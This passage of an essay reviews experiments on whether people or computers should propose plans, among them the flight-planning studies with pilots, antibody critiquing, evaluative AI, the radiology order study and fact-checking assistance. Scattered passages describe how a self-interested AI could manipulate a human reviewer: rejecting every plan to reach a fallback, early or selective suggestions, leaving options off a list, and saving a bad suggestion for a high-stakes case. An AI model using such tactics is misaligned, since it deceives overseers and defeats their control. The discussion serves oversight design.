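In the line example, if the judge has written down plans at 1, 3 and 4, an evaluator whose goal is 6 can praise the plan at 4 but can't add one at 6. If the list has ten plans, each drawn independently from what the person might ordinarily suggest, the expected harm is at most ten times that of a single suggestion, even if the evaluator is hostile and the judge always obeys it. The same limit holds for a quantilizer with q = 0.1, because in both cases no plan can be chosen more than ten times as often as the person would have suggested it.

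Both limits assume that the judge chooses a plan from the list. An evaluator that prefers an outcome at 9 would do best to criticize all three plans until the judge rejects them, because the fallback at 10 is much closer to 9 than any of the plans. The AI should therefore have to score the fallback too, so that the judge can see whether rejecting every plan is better. The AI could also get around the list through free-text comments. If it writes that the plan at 4 would be excellent with two small changes, and the judge makes them, the AI has proposed a plan of its own.

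## Experiments with pilots and technicians: drafting a plan or being handed one

The setter model assumes that a judge compares two plans the same way regardless of who wrote them or which came first, but people may not. In the early 1990s, researchers at Ohio State University and elsewhere watched airline pilots use a flight-planning program that could either work out the consequences of the pilot's routes or suggest a route itself.

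### Three versions of one program

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 pilots to reroute flights that had run into bad weather. The pilots came from eight major airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each spent about an hour and a half learning the flight-planning program, then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud.

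The program showed current and forecast weather on a map of the United States and could hold four routes at once for comparison. Ten pilots used each version:

- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes.
- In the constraints version, the pilot could also choose a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation to allow, then ask for the shortest route within those limits.
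- In the automatic version, the computer had already drawn a route when the case opened, one that avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation. The pilot could accept it, set other limits or sketch a different route.

The sketching version is a human-proposes design, though the computer only reported figures and never criticised a route. The automatic version is an AI-proposes design, but it gives the reviewer unusually good tools for writing a rival plan. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made the choice described.

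| Flight | Choice | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook | Computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet | Slower southern route | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans | Shorter northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### A poor suggestion

Layton and colleagues chose the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio because the program did badly on it. Thunderstorms were scattered across a wide area, and the program treated the forecast as certain. To avoid all predicted turbulence and precipitation, it drew an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged. A western route was clearly better, although the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes near its end.

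Among the pilots who sketched routes, 10% chose the eastern one, compared with 30% of those with the constraints version and 40% of those who saw the eastern route as soon as the case opened.

In the constraints version, the computer's answer depended on the limits the pilot set. A pilot who allowed no turbulence or precipitation got the eastern route, while one who allowed light turbulence and precipitation got the western one. The stricter limits sounded safer but produced the more dangerous plan, because the pilot couldn't require the route to stay well away from storms that might move, which was the limit that mattered.

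### Why "overreliance" doesn't explain it

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one kind of route in detail on this flight, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those with the constraints version. This is evidence against the obvious explanation for why the automatic group chose the poor route most often, which is that they trusted the computer and stopped thinking.

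Several of these pilots produced a western route, then rejected it solely because of its moderate turbulence. They had no third route in mind, so they took the computer's eastern one. They did not appear to consider what would happen if the forecast around the eastern route was wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had just chosen. In the setter model's terms, the computer's suggestion had become the fallback, and the western route had to be good enough to replace it.

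The flight from Portland shows more clearly what the suggestion changed. All 30 pilots went north of the storm. At one navigation point, the ten sketching pilots had to choose between turning south towards the destination and staying north for another leg. To choose, they had to zoom in on the map, which showed that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm. This led them to consider that the storm might move further than predicted, and six of the ten chose a route further from it. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 looked at it on the national map and accepted it without studying that point closely.

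Both routes were reasonable, so nobody made a mistake. But the pilots who sketched a route had to look at the right part of the map as they drew each leg, and this led them to ask the question that would have shown that the suggestion on the flight to San Antonio was poor.

This is why Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a shallow label. Some pilots did accept a bad output, but the word doesn't identify what in the design led them to do it. Telling pilots to be more suspicious would be the remedy if they trusted the system too much. But if the cause is that they can accept a finished route without ever looking at the edge of the storm, a warning will probably achieve little and the designer should change the display.

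The researchers made a similar mistake and remark that they had behaved like the pilots in the automatic version. They had predicted in general terms that suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they didn't notice that this applied to the Portland flight until they saw the results.

### What the sketching pilots missed

Sketching also had drawbacks. On the flight from Oakland, a line of storms blocked the way, with tailwinds to the north and headwinds to the south. Going south seemed natural because the southern part of the storms looked smaller, but it used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, compared with only one of the 20 pilots with the other versions. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind map.

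On the flight to San Antonio, one sketching pilot went east around the entire storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. He chose this route without any suggestion, by picking whichever next leg looked furthest from the nearest storm, and never compared whole routes. He said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Two other sketching pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route.

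The familiar advice to avoid too much automation and keep the person involved is too simplistic, according to Layton and colleagues, because involvement guarantees neither a wider search nor a satisfactory plan. Apart from the San Antonio flight, every plan the pilots chose was acceptable. The pilots also liked the program, and one said approvingly that using it was "like delegating responsibility".

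The fourth flight had no right answer. A single storm near Dallas was drifting towards the shorter northern route, which would save three minutes and about 2% of the fuel. A third of the pilots chose the southern route for the extra safety. If the program had offered only the northern route, they could not have made that choice. Layton and colleagues conclude that people must be able to write their own alternatives even when the computer makes suggestions, because they differ in how much risk they will accept to save time.

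### What ten pilots in each group can establish

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the same experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues write that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan (four pilots versus one). By Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 30% of the time even if the design made no difference. Reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 40% would take roughly 30 to 40 pilots in each group.

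The 40% also comes from a single flight, which the researchers picked because the program failed on it, so it isn't an estimate of how often pilots accept bad suggestions in general. Everyone took the four cases in the same order, so the pilots may have explored more on the later flights partly because they had got used to the program.

The differences in route, however, would arise by chance less than 0.4% of the time on the Portland flight and less than 4.4% of the time on the Oakland flight. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the version changed which routes pilots chose, and weaker evidence about how much more often a suggestion led them into a bad one. The think-aloud records supplement these figures by showing how a careful pilot could end up with the eastern route.

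*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (Layton, McCoy and colleagues, 1993) repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) drew on both groups. It concluded that a computer's suggestion that comes early in a person's own evaluation of the problem can significantly affect how the person assesses the situation and evaluates the alternatives.

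The effect on assessment is more worrying because a reviewer who has misjudged the storms will also misjudge any rival plan. Adding more plans later may therefore not help much. This supports having people draft before they see the AI's proposal, but only indirectly, since none of the three versions made pilots finish a route before they could see the computer's.

The behavior of one pilot who used the constraints version suggests that having a rough idea of a plan is not a substitute for drafting one. On the Portland flight, he looked at the radar and decided to go north. He then asked the computer for a route, remarked that the result was about what he had in mind, and accepted it without exploring another in detail. Choosing the direction himself had not made him look closely at where the route passed near the storm.

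### Showing the best route of each kind

Layton and colleagues wanted to keep the computer's ability to search without losing the pilot's attention. They proposed that the computer find the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it, and leave the pilot to compare them. On the flight to San Antonio, this would have put a western route beside the eastern one from the start. The pilot would have had to look at the weather to choose between them, instead of accepting the eastern route because it was the only one left.

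This is a more useful form of competition than asking the same program for its top two routes, which might both run through the same gap. Requiring the routes to differ in kind produces a real alternative even though the program ranks one of them higher. This rule is easiest to apply when the kinds are obvious, as with a storm in the middle of a map. It would be harder to apply for the dispatcher with the broken-down lorry, whose options might differ in which vehicle takes the load, which shops wait, or who works late.

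Layton and colleagues also suggested a map that hides every leg with more than light turbulence, so that pilots can look for routes among those that remain. The program could also warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or refuse to suggest it. They didn't test these ideas. They also warned that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one that the computer hadn't found, or fail to notice that all the routes shown were poor.

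Some airline software has moved in this direction. Kalitta Air's *Transforming Flight Planning* (2026) describes a system that fully computes several routes at once, so dispatchers no longer have to compare estimates. The system also uses colours to show which reroutes are valid. Comparing the routes should help if they differ enough, but the colours could recreate the old problem, since a dispatcher may be able to pick a valid route without thinking about how the weather might change.

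### Software that criticises the person's answer

The program could have helped the sketching pilots on the Oakland flight by pointing out the headwinds, without suggesting a route. Software that does this is called a critiquing system, and Woods preferred this kind of adviser. *Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes such systems as also suggesting improvements and alternatives to the user's plan. A system that offers alternatives is partly proposing actions, but it does so after the person has committed to an answer. Critiquing systems are forerunners of what researchers now call evaluative AI.

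One of the better experiments comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a laboratory must check whether the patient's blood contains antibodies that would attack the donated red cells. A technician mixes the patient's serum with several samples of cells of known types and works out from the pattern of reactions which antibodies are present. The technician can easily rule out an antibody too soon or miss one that another is masking, and a wrong answer may harm the patient.

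In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues compared two groups of medical technologists identifying antibodies. One group used software that criticised their work, and the other had no decision support. Over four test cases, the group with the software misidentified antibodies significantly less often.

The study compared the critic with no help at all, so it shows that a critic can be useful but not whether it is better than a program that supplies the answer. An overall error rate for four cases also can't show whether the critic helps when its own knowledge is inadequate, which is when the flight planner did harm.

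There is good reason to expect software with gaps in its knowledge to do less harm as a critic than as a proposer. Suppose it has no information about a rare antibody. As a proposer, it names a different antibody, and the technician has to notice that a plausible answer is wrong. As a critic, it may raise no objection, which leaves the technician about as likely to be right as without it. Even a program that has only one rule for ruling out antibodies, and so can't identify one, can be a useful critic because it can catch every breach of that rule.

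A critic with a gap in its knowledge can still do harm in two ways. It might flag a correct answer as wrong because it doesn't cover the unusual case, and the technician might then change the answer. Or the technician might take the lack of a warning as approval and skip a check they would otherwise have made. The critic could reduce the second risk by listing what it has checked, so that the technician doesn't assume it has ruled out a rare antibody.

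### When person and machine both supply options

Letting the person and the computer both propose options may not solve the problem that people miss good routes and computers suggest bad ones. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber had 30 people carry out a simulated control task at various levels of their ten-level automation scale, and the automation sometimes failed. Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer generated options jointly than when either generated them alone.

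The automation helped performance most when it carried out the actions, but only while it was working normally. When it failed, people who hadn't been carrying out the actions themselves recovered more slowly. Having the computer select among the options reduced workload and helped people understand the situation better, but improved performance only slightly.

The finding on joint generation is a serious objection to mixed designs, but it may apply mainly to fast tasks, where the situation gets worse while people read the computer's options, think of others and compare the two sets. In two versions of the flight planner, pilots could also combine their own routes with the computer's, and on the Oakland flight they did better than the pilots who only sketched. Those pilots weren't under time pressure. A dispatcher with ten minutes and a warming lorry is under some, but less than people doing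 the fast tasks.

The timing of the AI's input may also matter. In joint generation, the person has to divide their attention between the AI's options and their own while still thinking, whereas a critic responds only after the person has an answer. The technologists' results are therefore compatible with Endsley and Kaber's. Together they give some support to withholding the AI's input until the person has finished a draft, at least when the person has time to write one.

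The two lines of work differ more on why reviewers fail. Kaber and Endsley class accepting or rejecting a computer's actions as out-of-the-loop work, along with monitoring, which suggests that involving the person more would help. But most pilots with the automatic version were heavily involved on the San Antonio flight, and four of the ten still chose the poor route because they had no reason to examine its weak point.

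### A fallible tool with no aims

The flight planner wrongly proposed the eastern route, but it only showed the route on a map with some figures and no argument in its favor. The weather information that exposed the problem was one click away, and the pilots were experts at reading it. A proposer can therefore mislead a competent reviewer without manipulation, just by presenting a finished answer before the reviewer has thought about the problem. There is little reason to think people have since become immune to this.

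An AI steering the pilot east could exploit the same habits. It could send its suggestion before the pilot had opened the weather map, then offer a western route with an obvious patch of turbulence for the pilot to reject. It could also write a persuasive explanation, which the old program couldn't do. But an honest explanation could be very valuable. If the pilots had been warned that the route was safe only if the gap stayed open, they would have known exactly what to check.

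The specific mistake matters less today, since an AI may well consider that a forecast could be wrong. But its remaining mistakes are likely to be less familiar, and the reviewer may not have 9,300 hours of experience or a map that shows the problem. The experiments also provide little evidence about approval fatigue, because each pilot handled only four cases in one sitting.

If a tool has no aims of its own, an airline could at least weigh its benefits against its harm. Suppose the program makes a poor suggestion on one flight in 1,000, pilots behave as they did in the experiment, and the other 999 flights are all like the one from Oakland, which is a generous assumption. On the Oakland flight, pilots who sketched their own routes lost eight minutes 40% of the time, and pilots with the automatic version never did. The suggestions would therefore save an average of 3.2 minutes per flight,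 or about 53 hours over the 999 flights. On the flight with the poor suggestion, the chance of choosing the poor route would rise from 10% to 40%, which adds one poor choice roughly every 3,300 flights. That might be a worthwhile trade-off, and it would improve as the program's mistakes became rarer, unless pilots became less watchful.

This calculation depends on the bad suggestions being unrelated to what the program would gain from them. An AI with its own aims could make good suggestions on 999 flights and save the bad one for the flight where it mattered most, when the reviewer had good reason to trust it.

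## Experiments with current AI: adviser, critic and second opinion

The blood-bank study compared having a critic with having no help, and the flight planner offered routes or figures but no criticism. Newer experiments, most of which use machine-learning models, compare advice and criticism more directly. Their results favor critics less than the older work might suggest.

### Evidence without a recommendation

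In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always gives an answer, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose to do, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. Of more than 100 people at a talk, three preferred Bluster. Miller objects that AI systems which recommend an answer and explain it work like Bluster.

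Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, works like Prudence. The person picks a hypothesis, such as a diagnosis, and the system shows the evidence for and against it without recommending anything. Miller argues that a recommendation fixes people's attention on one answer and leaves a doctor judging the machine's reasoning instead of the patient's symptoms. Experts tend to narrow a problem to a few likely options by intuition, then look for evidence on each. Evaluative AI is meant to help with the second step. Miller intends it for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where an accountable person has time to explore, so a dispatcher with ten minutes is a borderline case.

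This isn't always a pure human-proposes design, because Miller also allows the system to narrow the options to a manageable set. Software that removes "unlikely" diagnoses does some of the proposing, even if it never recommends a diagnosis.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that calculates the evidence. For a hypothesis h and one feature x of the case, the weight of evidence is

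woe(h | x) = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose a third of houses sell for a high price, so the odds of a high price are 1 to 2. If 60% of high-priced houses are excellently built, compared with 15% of the others, excellent construction has a weight of log 4, or about 1.39. If 20% of high-priced houses are very old, compared with 40% of the others, being very old has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.69. An excellently built, very old house has a total weight of about 0.69, which doubles the odds to 1 to 1 and raises the chance of a high price from 33% to 50%.

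Adding the weights this way assumes that the features are independent once the price is known. People can also discount a weight they consider irrelevant. For example, a doctor looking at a picture of a mole could ignore a large weight that comes from dense hair on the skin.

The formula doesn't completely hide the model's opinion. When all the hypotheses start out equally likely, the model's choice is the one with the largest total weight, so anyone who adds up the weights can work out what the model would have recommended.

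### Two tests with different results

Le and colleagues asked 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses was priced low, medium or high, based on six features such as age and location. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. The second saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw the evidence for all three price levels, also without a prediction.

The Brier score in the table is the average squared gap between the probability people gave and the truth, so lower is better.

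| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for a hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Agreed with the model when it was right | 82% | 59% | 76% |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Total time | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

The group with evidence for all three prices did significantly better than the other two and took no longer. It did better because it was better at telling good advice from bad. People who saw the prediction agreed with it only 8 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The gap was 22 points for the group with all the evidence.

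However, Le and colleagues chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them, which makes disagreeing with it unusually useful. If people agreed at the same rates with a model that was right more than about 76% of the time, the plain prediction would produce more right answers. Evidence can also mislead people without any recommendation. For one high-priced house, the weights pointed to "medium", and everyone followed them.

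*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such improvement. Its 375 participants, all from Germany, estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income, given 20 personal characteristics. Participants could earn up to £6 for accuracy. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 people in the pool.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
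|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The last row is meant to represent evaluative AI. The group in that row had the worst average score, although the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Of its 91 people, 63% opened the evidence in every round.

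The two studies disagree about accuracy, but less about time than they seem to. Kornowicz found that people with evidence were slower than those with no help or only a recommendation, because reading the evidence takes time. Le and colleagues had no such comparison groups, since everyone in their study saw some evidence. Among people who saw evidence, neither study found that withholding the recommendation made them slower.

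Several things could explain the difference in accuracy. Kornowicz's task had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and seeing "all the hypotheses" added little. Participants also saw the evidence only if they asked for it, and each made only four estimates, so the results are noisy. Kornowicz measured mental effort instead of reliance and found no difference between the groups. But when people described how they had decided, those with no help mentioned 3.1 characteristics on average and those with evidence on request mentioned 1.6, so having no recommendation to follow didn't necessarily make people think more for themselves.

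A later experiment suggests that measuring only accuracy can miss an effect. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Accuracy didn't differ measurably between the groups, but people who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those given only a recommendation.

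What changed was how much evidence people needed before answering "yes". Signal detection theory measures this with

c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]

where H is the share of real themes a person accepts, F is the share of false ones they accept, and Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A lower c means accepting themes on weaker evidence. Recommendations lowered c by 0.19 compared with no help, or by 0.34 when the AI also explained itself. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not a significant change.

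Unaided people were already very reluctant to answer "yes" (c was around 1.16, where zero is neutral), so the shift towards zero that Benk and Miller call a hidden bias isn't obviously a mistake. The shift is more worrying for someone whose job is to be hard to convince, such as a forensic analyst matching suspects. Knowing more about the task helped people tell real themes from false ones but didn't protect them from the shift.

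### An adviser, a coach and a delegate

All of these tasks supplied the possible answers in advance. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), people negotiated and had to invent their own offers. Groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player, and nobody knew the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green. The other two privately accepted or declined, and if both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade.

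The 243 participants each played three games, with a different kind of help in each:

- The adviser suggested a move and gave a reason. The player could submit it, change it or ignore it.
- The coach waited for the player to draft a move and then commented on it.
- The delegate chose and made the move itself, with no veto.

The AI proposes the actions in the adviser design, and the human proposes them in the coach design. All three kinds of help used Gemini 2.5 Flash. Everyone in a group had the same kind and could choose on each turn whether to use it. The gains below are changes in a group's profit as a share of the largest possible profit. That share averaged 0.537 for groups without AI.

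| Help | Gain for the group | Would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.006 | 44% |
| Coach | +0.026 | 15% |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 19% |
| None | – | 21% |

The adviser was by far the most popular, although it had the smallest measured gain. One player who liked it wrote that it helped when the strategy became less obvious and still left them in full control.

The delegate's advantage is uncertain. Its p-value was 0.033 before correcting for the three comparisons and 0.10 after. The groups without AI also came from an earlier study, so nobody was randomly assigned to play with or without it. The estimated gain of 0.084 may well be too large, because it would put the delegate groups at about 0.62, above the 0.595 that the AI scored in simulations where it played every turn, even though people delegated only about half of their proposals.

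Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". People often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions, and when they changed an offer, they lowered it more often than they raised it. Only 30.5% revised their offer after reading the coach's comments. When deciding whether to accept someone else's offer, people kept their first decision 96% of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

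The filter can't be the main explanation for the adviser's poor result, though. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help created an average joint profit of 3.20, nearly as much as the delegate's 3.29, and their numbers were almost equal. The larger difference was in the offers people made without using the AI, which were worth 2.68 in adviser games and 3.11 in delegate games. If those had been equally good, about four-fifths of the gap in profit per trade would have disappeared. Perhaps the delegate's bolder offers encouraged other players to make better ones. Or, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, skilled players may have been more likely to play for themselves when the only alternative was handing over the whole move.

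The time limit also put the adviser and coach at a disadvantage. Players had 60 seconds per proposal, and the AI took more than 10 seconds to respond. A player using the coach had to write a draft, wait for comments, read them and revise within that minute. A critic might still help someone who has more time. But the experiment does show that two designs can differ completely in who proposes and still produce results too similar to tell apart.

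### Reading the X-ray first

The flight-planning study suggested that people should draft a plan before seeing the computer's, but didn't test this. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested the idea with 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's readings alongside the image. The other eight recorded their own reading first, then saw the AI's and could revise their own.

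The AI influenced radiologists less when they committed to their own judgment before seeing its flags. They reported 71% of flagged findings when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they saw them later. The software showed a flag only when the AI's confidence reached 60%, so Fogliato and colleagues could measure the flag's own effect by comparing findings just above and below that threshold. A flag raised the chance that radiologists would report a finding by 24 percentage points when they saw it from the start and by 11 when they saw it later. The order made little difference for findings that needed immediate care.

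The radiologists who went first then hardly changed anything. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, including about 5% of those where they had disagreed with the AI. Whether this is good depends on who was right. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, accuracy was as follows:

| | AI's reading from the start | Own reading first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
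| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The AI was right much more often than it was wrong, so the radiologists who saw it from the start did slightly better overall (91% against 90% on all findings). Neither figure is impressive, because only 7% of the findings were present and someone who answered "absent" every time would have scored 93%. With so few radiologists, the study couldn't reliably detect a small difference in accuracy.

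Drafting first did not take measurably longer, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per image. But the radiologists who drafted first found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer may have made them more confident in it. This is a drawback of drafting first, because the commitment that protects a good judgement from a bad suggestion also makes it harder for the AI to correct a mistake.

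Some experts accept an AI that gives its opinion only after they have made a decision. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed software that predicts an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. To protect the nine infants in the trial, the team could show clinicians a prediction only after the clinicians had decided on further treatment. The clinicians came to trust predictions that they could check against their own assessment, which a simple graph helped them do. The study included only three clinicians and didn't measure accuracy, so it is evidence about what experts will accept but doesn't show that they made better decisions.

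### Help for people who check AI answers

A reviewer may also use one AI to help judge another's output. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate. A fact-checking AI searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for an individual rater.

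The researchers then focused on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, so people could contribute more. Ten separate groups saw different parts of its output or none of it.

Showing raters the checker's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, worked best. This raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the hidden verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help). Adding the reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the checker was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing the verdict with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance, while showing the verdict alone led to a decline that was not statistically significant.

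One group of raters saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance, but it also didn't help the raters when the checker was right. They may have ignored both arguments, so contrasting two arguments is a less promising remedy than it first appears.

In a follow-up, Jain and colleagues let the AI alone decide the cases it was confident about and sent the rest, with the quotations, to several raters. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, more often than people or the AI alone. But after the same pool of raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and seeing the full output with verdict and confidence left them less accurate than having no help. Help that suits a beginner may therefore hinder an experienced reviewer.

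The experiment didn't test whether an AI could mislead raters by selecting genuine quotations that all supported the wrong conclusion. A rater who saw no verdict might be less suspicious of such quotations.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They used the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, covering expert knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%.

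When the AI's first choice was right, accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points, or about eight more right answers out of 46. When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, or about four more out of 76, which could be due to chance. The pattern fits the other studies, but 122 questions are too few to establish how large the difference is.

People also tended to anchor on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was right. Two answers from one model are therefore a weak substitute for a competing adviser.

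Xu and colleagues also tried splitting questions into smaller ones and sending people the parts where the AI was unsure. This helped with some long documents and factual searches, but not with detecting deception. For a conversation about gardening in which an AI might be acting suspiciously, the model produced subtasks about gardening but none about whether the AI was being deceptive. A reviewer who works through an AI's list of things to check can miss whatever the AI left out.

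### Who proposes, and how much people see

These experiments vary different things, and few of them isolate the effect of who proposes.

| Comparison | What changes in the AI's role | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser and coach (Zhu and colleagues) | It proposes a move or comments on the player's | The content of the help, and the time left to use it |
| AI reading first or second (Fogliato and colleagues) | When its reading appears | Nothing by the end, since both groups see the same information |
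| Evidence with or without a recommendation (Kornowicz) | Whether it names an answer | In one group, people must ask for the evidence |
| Prediction or evidence for all prices (Le and colleagues) | Whether it names an answer | Evidence on three prices instead of one |
| Parts of a fact-check (Jain and colleagues) | Whether it gives a verdict | How much of its work people see |
| Two answers or no help (Xu and colleagues) | Whether it suggests answers | People also get its explanations |

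The comparison of the adviser and the coach comes closest to a direct test of the two designs. The radiologists' experiment is cleaner, but it tests the effect of order, and the AI gives its own reading in both versions. In the house-price study, the better result could come from leaving out the recommendation or from adding evidence. A group that saw both the model's prediction and the evidence for all three prices would have separated these two effects.

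In most of these tasks, apart from the negotiation, people answered a question with a fixed right answer, often by choosing from a list. The tasks are good tests of whether an AI's suggestion distorts a person's judgement, but they can't measure how many good plans a person would have failed to think of.

### When an AI corrects a human adviser

A critic can also affect how other people see the person it corrects. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people each played a student planning courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser missed the problem at first. Then either the adviser found it in a rule book, the adviser asked an AI to check, or an AI monitoring the conversation flagged it. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

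Participants still trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to use that adviser again. Their trust in the AI that caught the mistake did not increase. It made no significant difference whether the adviser had called on the AI or the AI had stepped in automatically.

An adviser who knows this has a reason to run the check before the client is watching, or to skip it. Kim and colleagues didn't test how advisers respond, and each participant saw only one session, in which the AI never made a mistake. Trust in the AI might grow if clients saw it catch several errors, or fall the first time it objected to a sound plan.

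## How many good options people and AI systems each miss

Most of the experiments on current AI couldn't measure coverage because the researchers supplied the possible answers. Since about 1980, psychologists have studied how people come up with options, which they call "act generation".

### Short lists that look complete

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues gave college students realistic problems and asked what could be done about them. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a technical report from this line of work, says that students rarely came up with all the actions worth considering, and that several studies replicated this. In one of these studies, students who were offered substantial sums for good performance listed neither more actions nor better ones. So the cause probably isn't laziness, and telling a dispatcher to try harder is unlikely to produce a fourth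 option.

People are also bad at noticing that something is missing. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. In *Fault trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people were "quite insensitive" to what a tree left out. For example, a tree of reasons for late deliveries might have branches for vehicles, drivers and traffic but none for the loading bay. Leaving out the loading bay should make people think a delay is much more likely to have an unlisted cause, but people in the experiment barely adjusted for such omissions.

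If people also fail to notice what is missing from lists of actions, both designs are affected. A dispatcher who writes down three options wouldn't notice that a fourth is missing, and neither would a reviewer who reads three options from an AI. An AI could steer people away from a plan by leaving it off the list, with little risk that anyone would ask about it. The fault-tree study also found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was shown as two separate branches. An AI could use this to make a risk look bigger without writing anything false.

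### When the first idea is enough

Experts in some fields need to consider only a few options. Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) found in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess* that the first move a skilled player thinks of is usually a good one. Adriaan de Groot had already shown that world-class players don't consider many more moves than weaker experts do, but turn to the promising ones much sooner. Strong players also play nearly as well when they have to play fast.

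Chess is unusually good at producing this skill because the rules never change, players see similar positions thousands of times, and they can review a lost game to find the move they missed. A dispatcher who has handled fifty breakdowns has some of this experience, but nobody points out the options that never came up, such as a half-empty lorry passing nearby, and no record of the decision includes them. Experience therefore probably teaches people more about their bad choices than about the options they missed. Expertise can also get in the way of new ideas, and Bilalić et al. (2008) trace how prior knowledge both helps and hinders through many traditions of research on creativity.

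How much someone loses by considering only a few options also depends on how much the options differ in value. Suppose a problem has nine worthwhile options, and someone thinks of three at random and picks the best of those. If all nine are worth about the same, missing the other six makes almost no difference. If one is worth 100 and the others are worth 40, the three include the best option a third of the time, and the average result is 60. An expert whose first idea is usually the best one would lose much less.

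A person's own list is good enough when the problem is familiar or when several solutions are nearly as good as the best. But when the problem is unusual and one option is far better than the rest, the person may miss it and choose something much worse. The pilots who sketched their own routes without looking at the wind map were experienced, but they still missed the tailwinds.

### AI ideas are better on average and more alike

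The best-documented comparison of ideas from people and AI concerns new products. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 picked at random from those that MBA students wrote in 2021, before language models were in wide use. The students had to invent a physical product for college students that would sell for $50 or less. GPT-4 got the same instructions, and for half of its ideas it also saw six ideas that had done well in earlier years.

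College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0% (definitely not) to 100% (definitely). Other raters judged how novel the ideas were.

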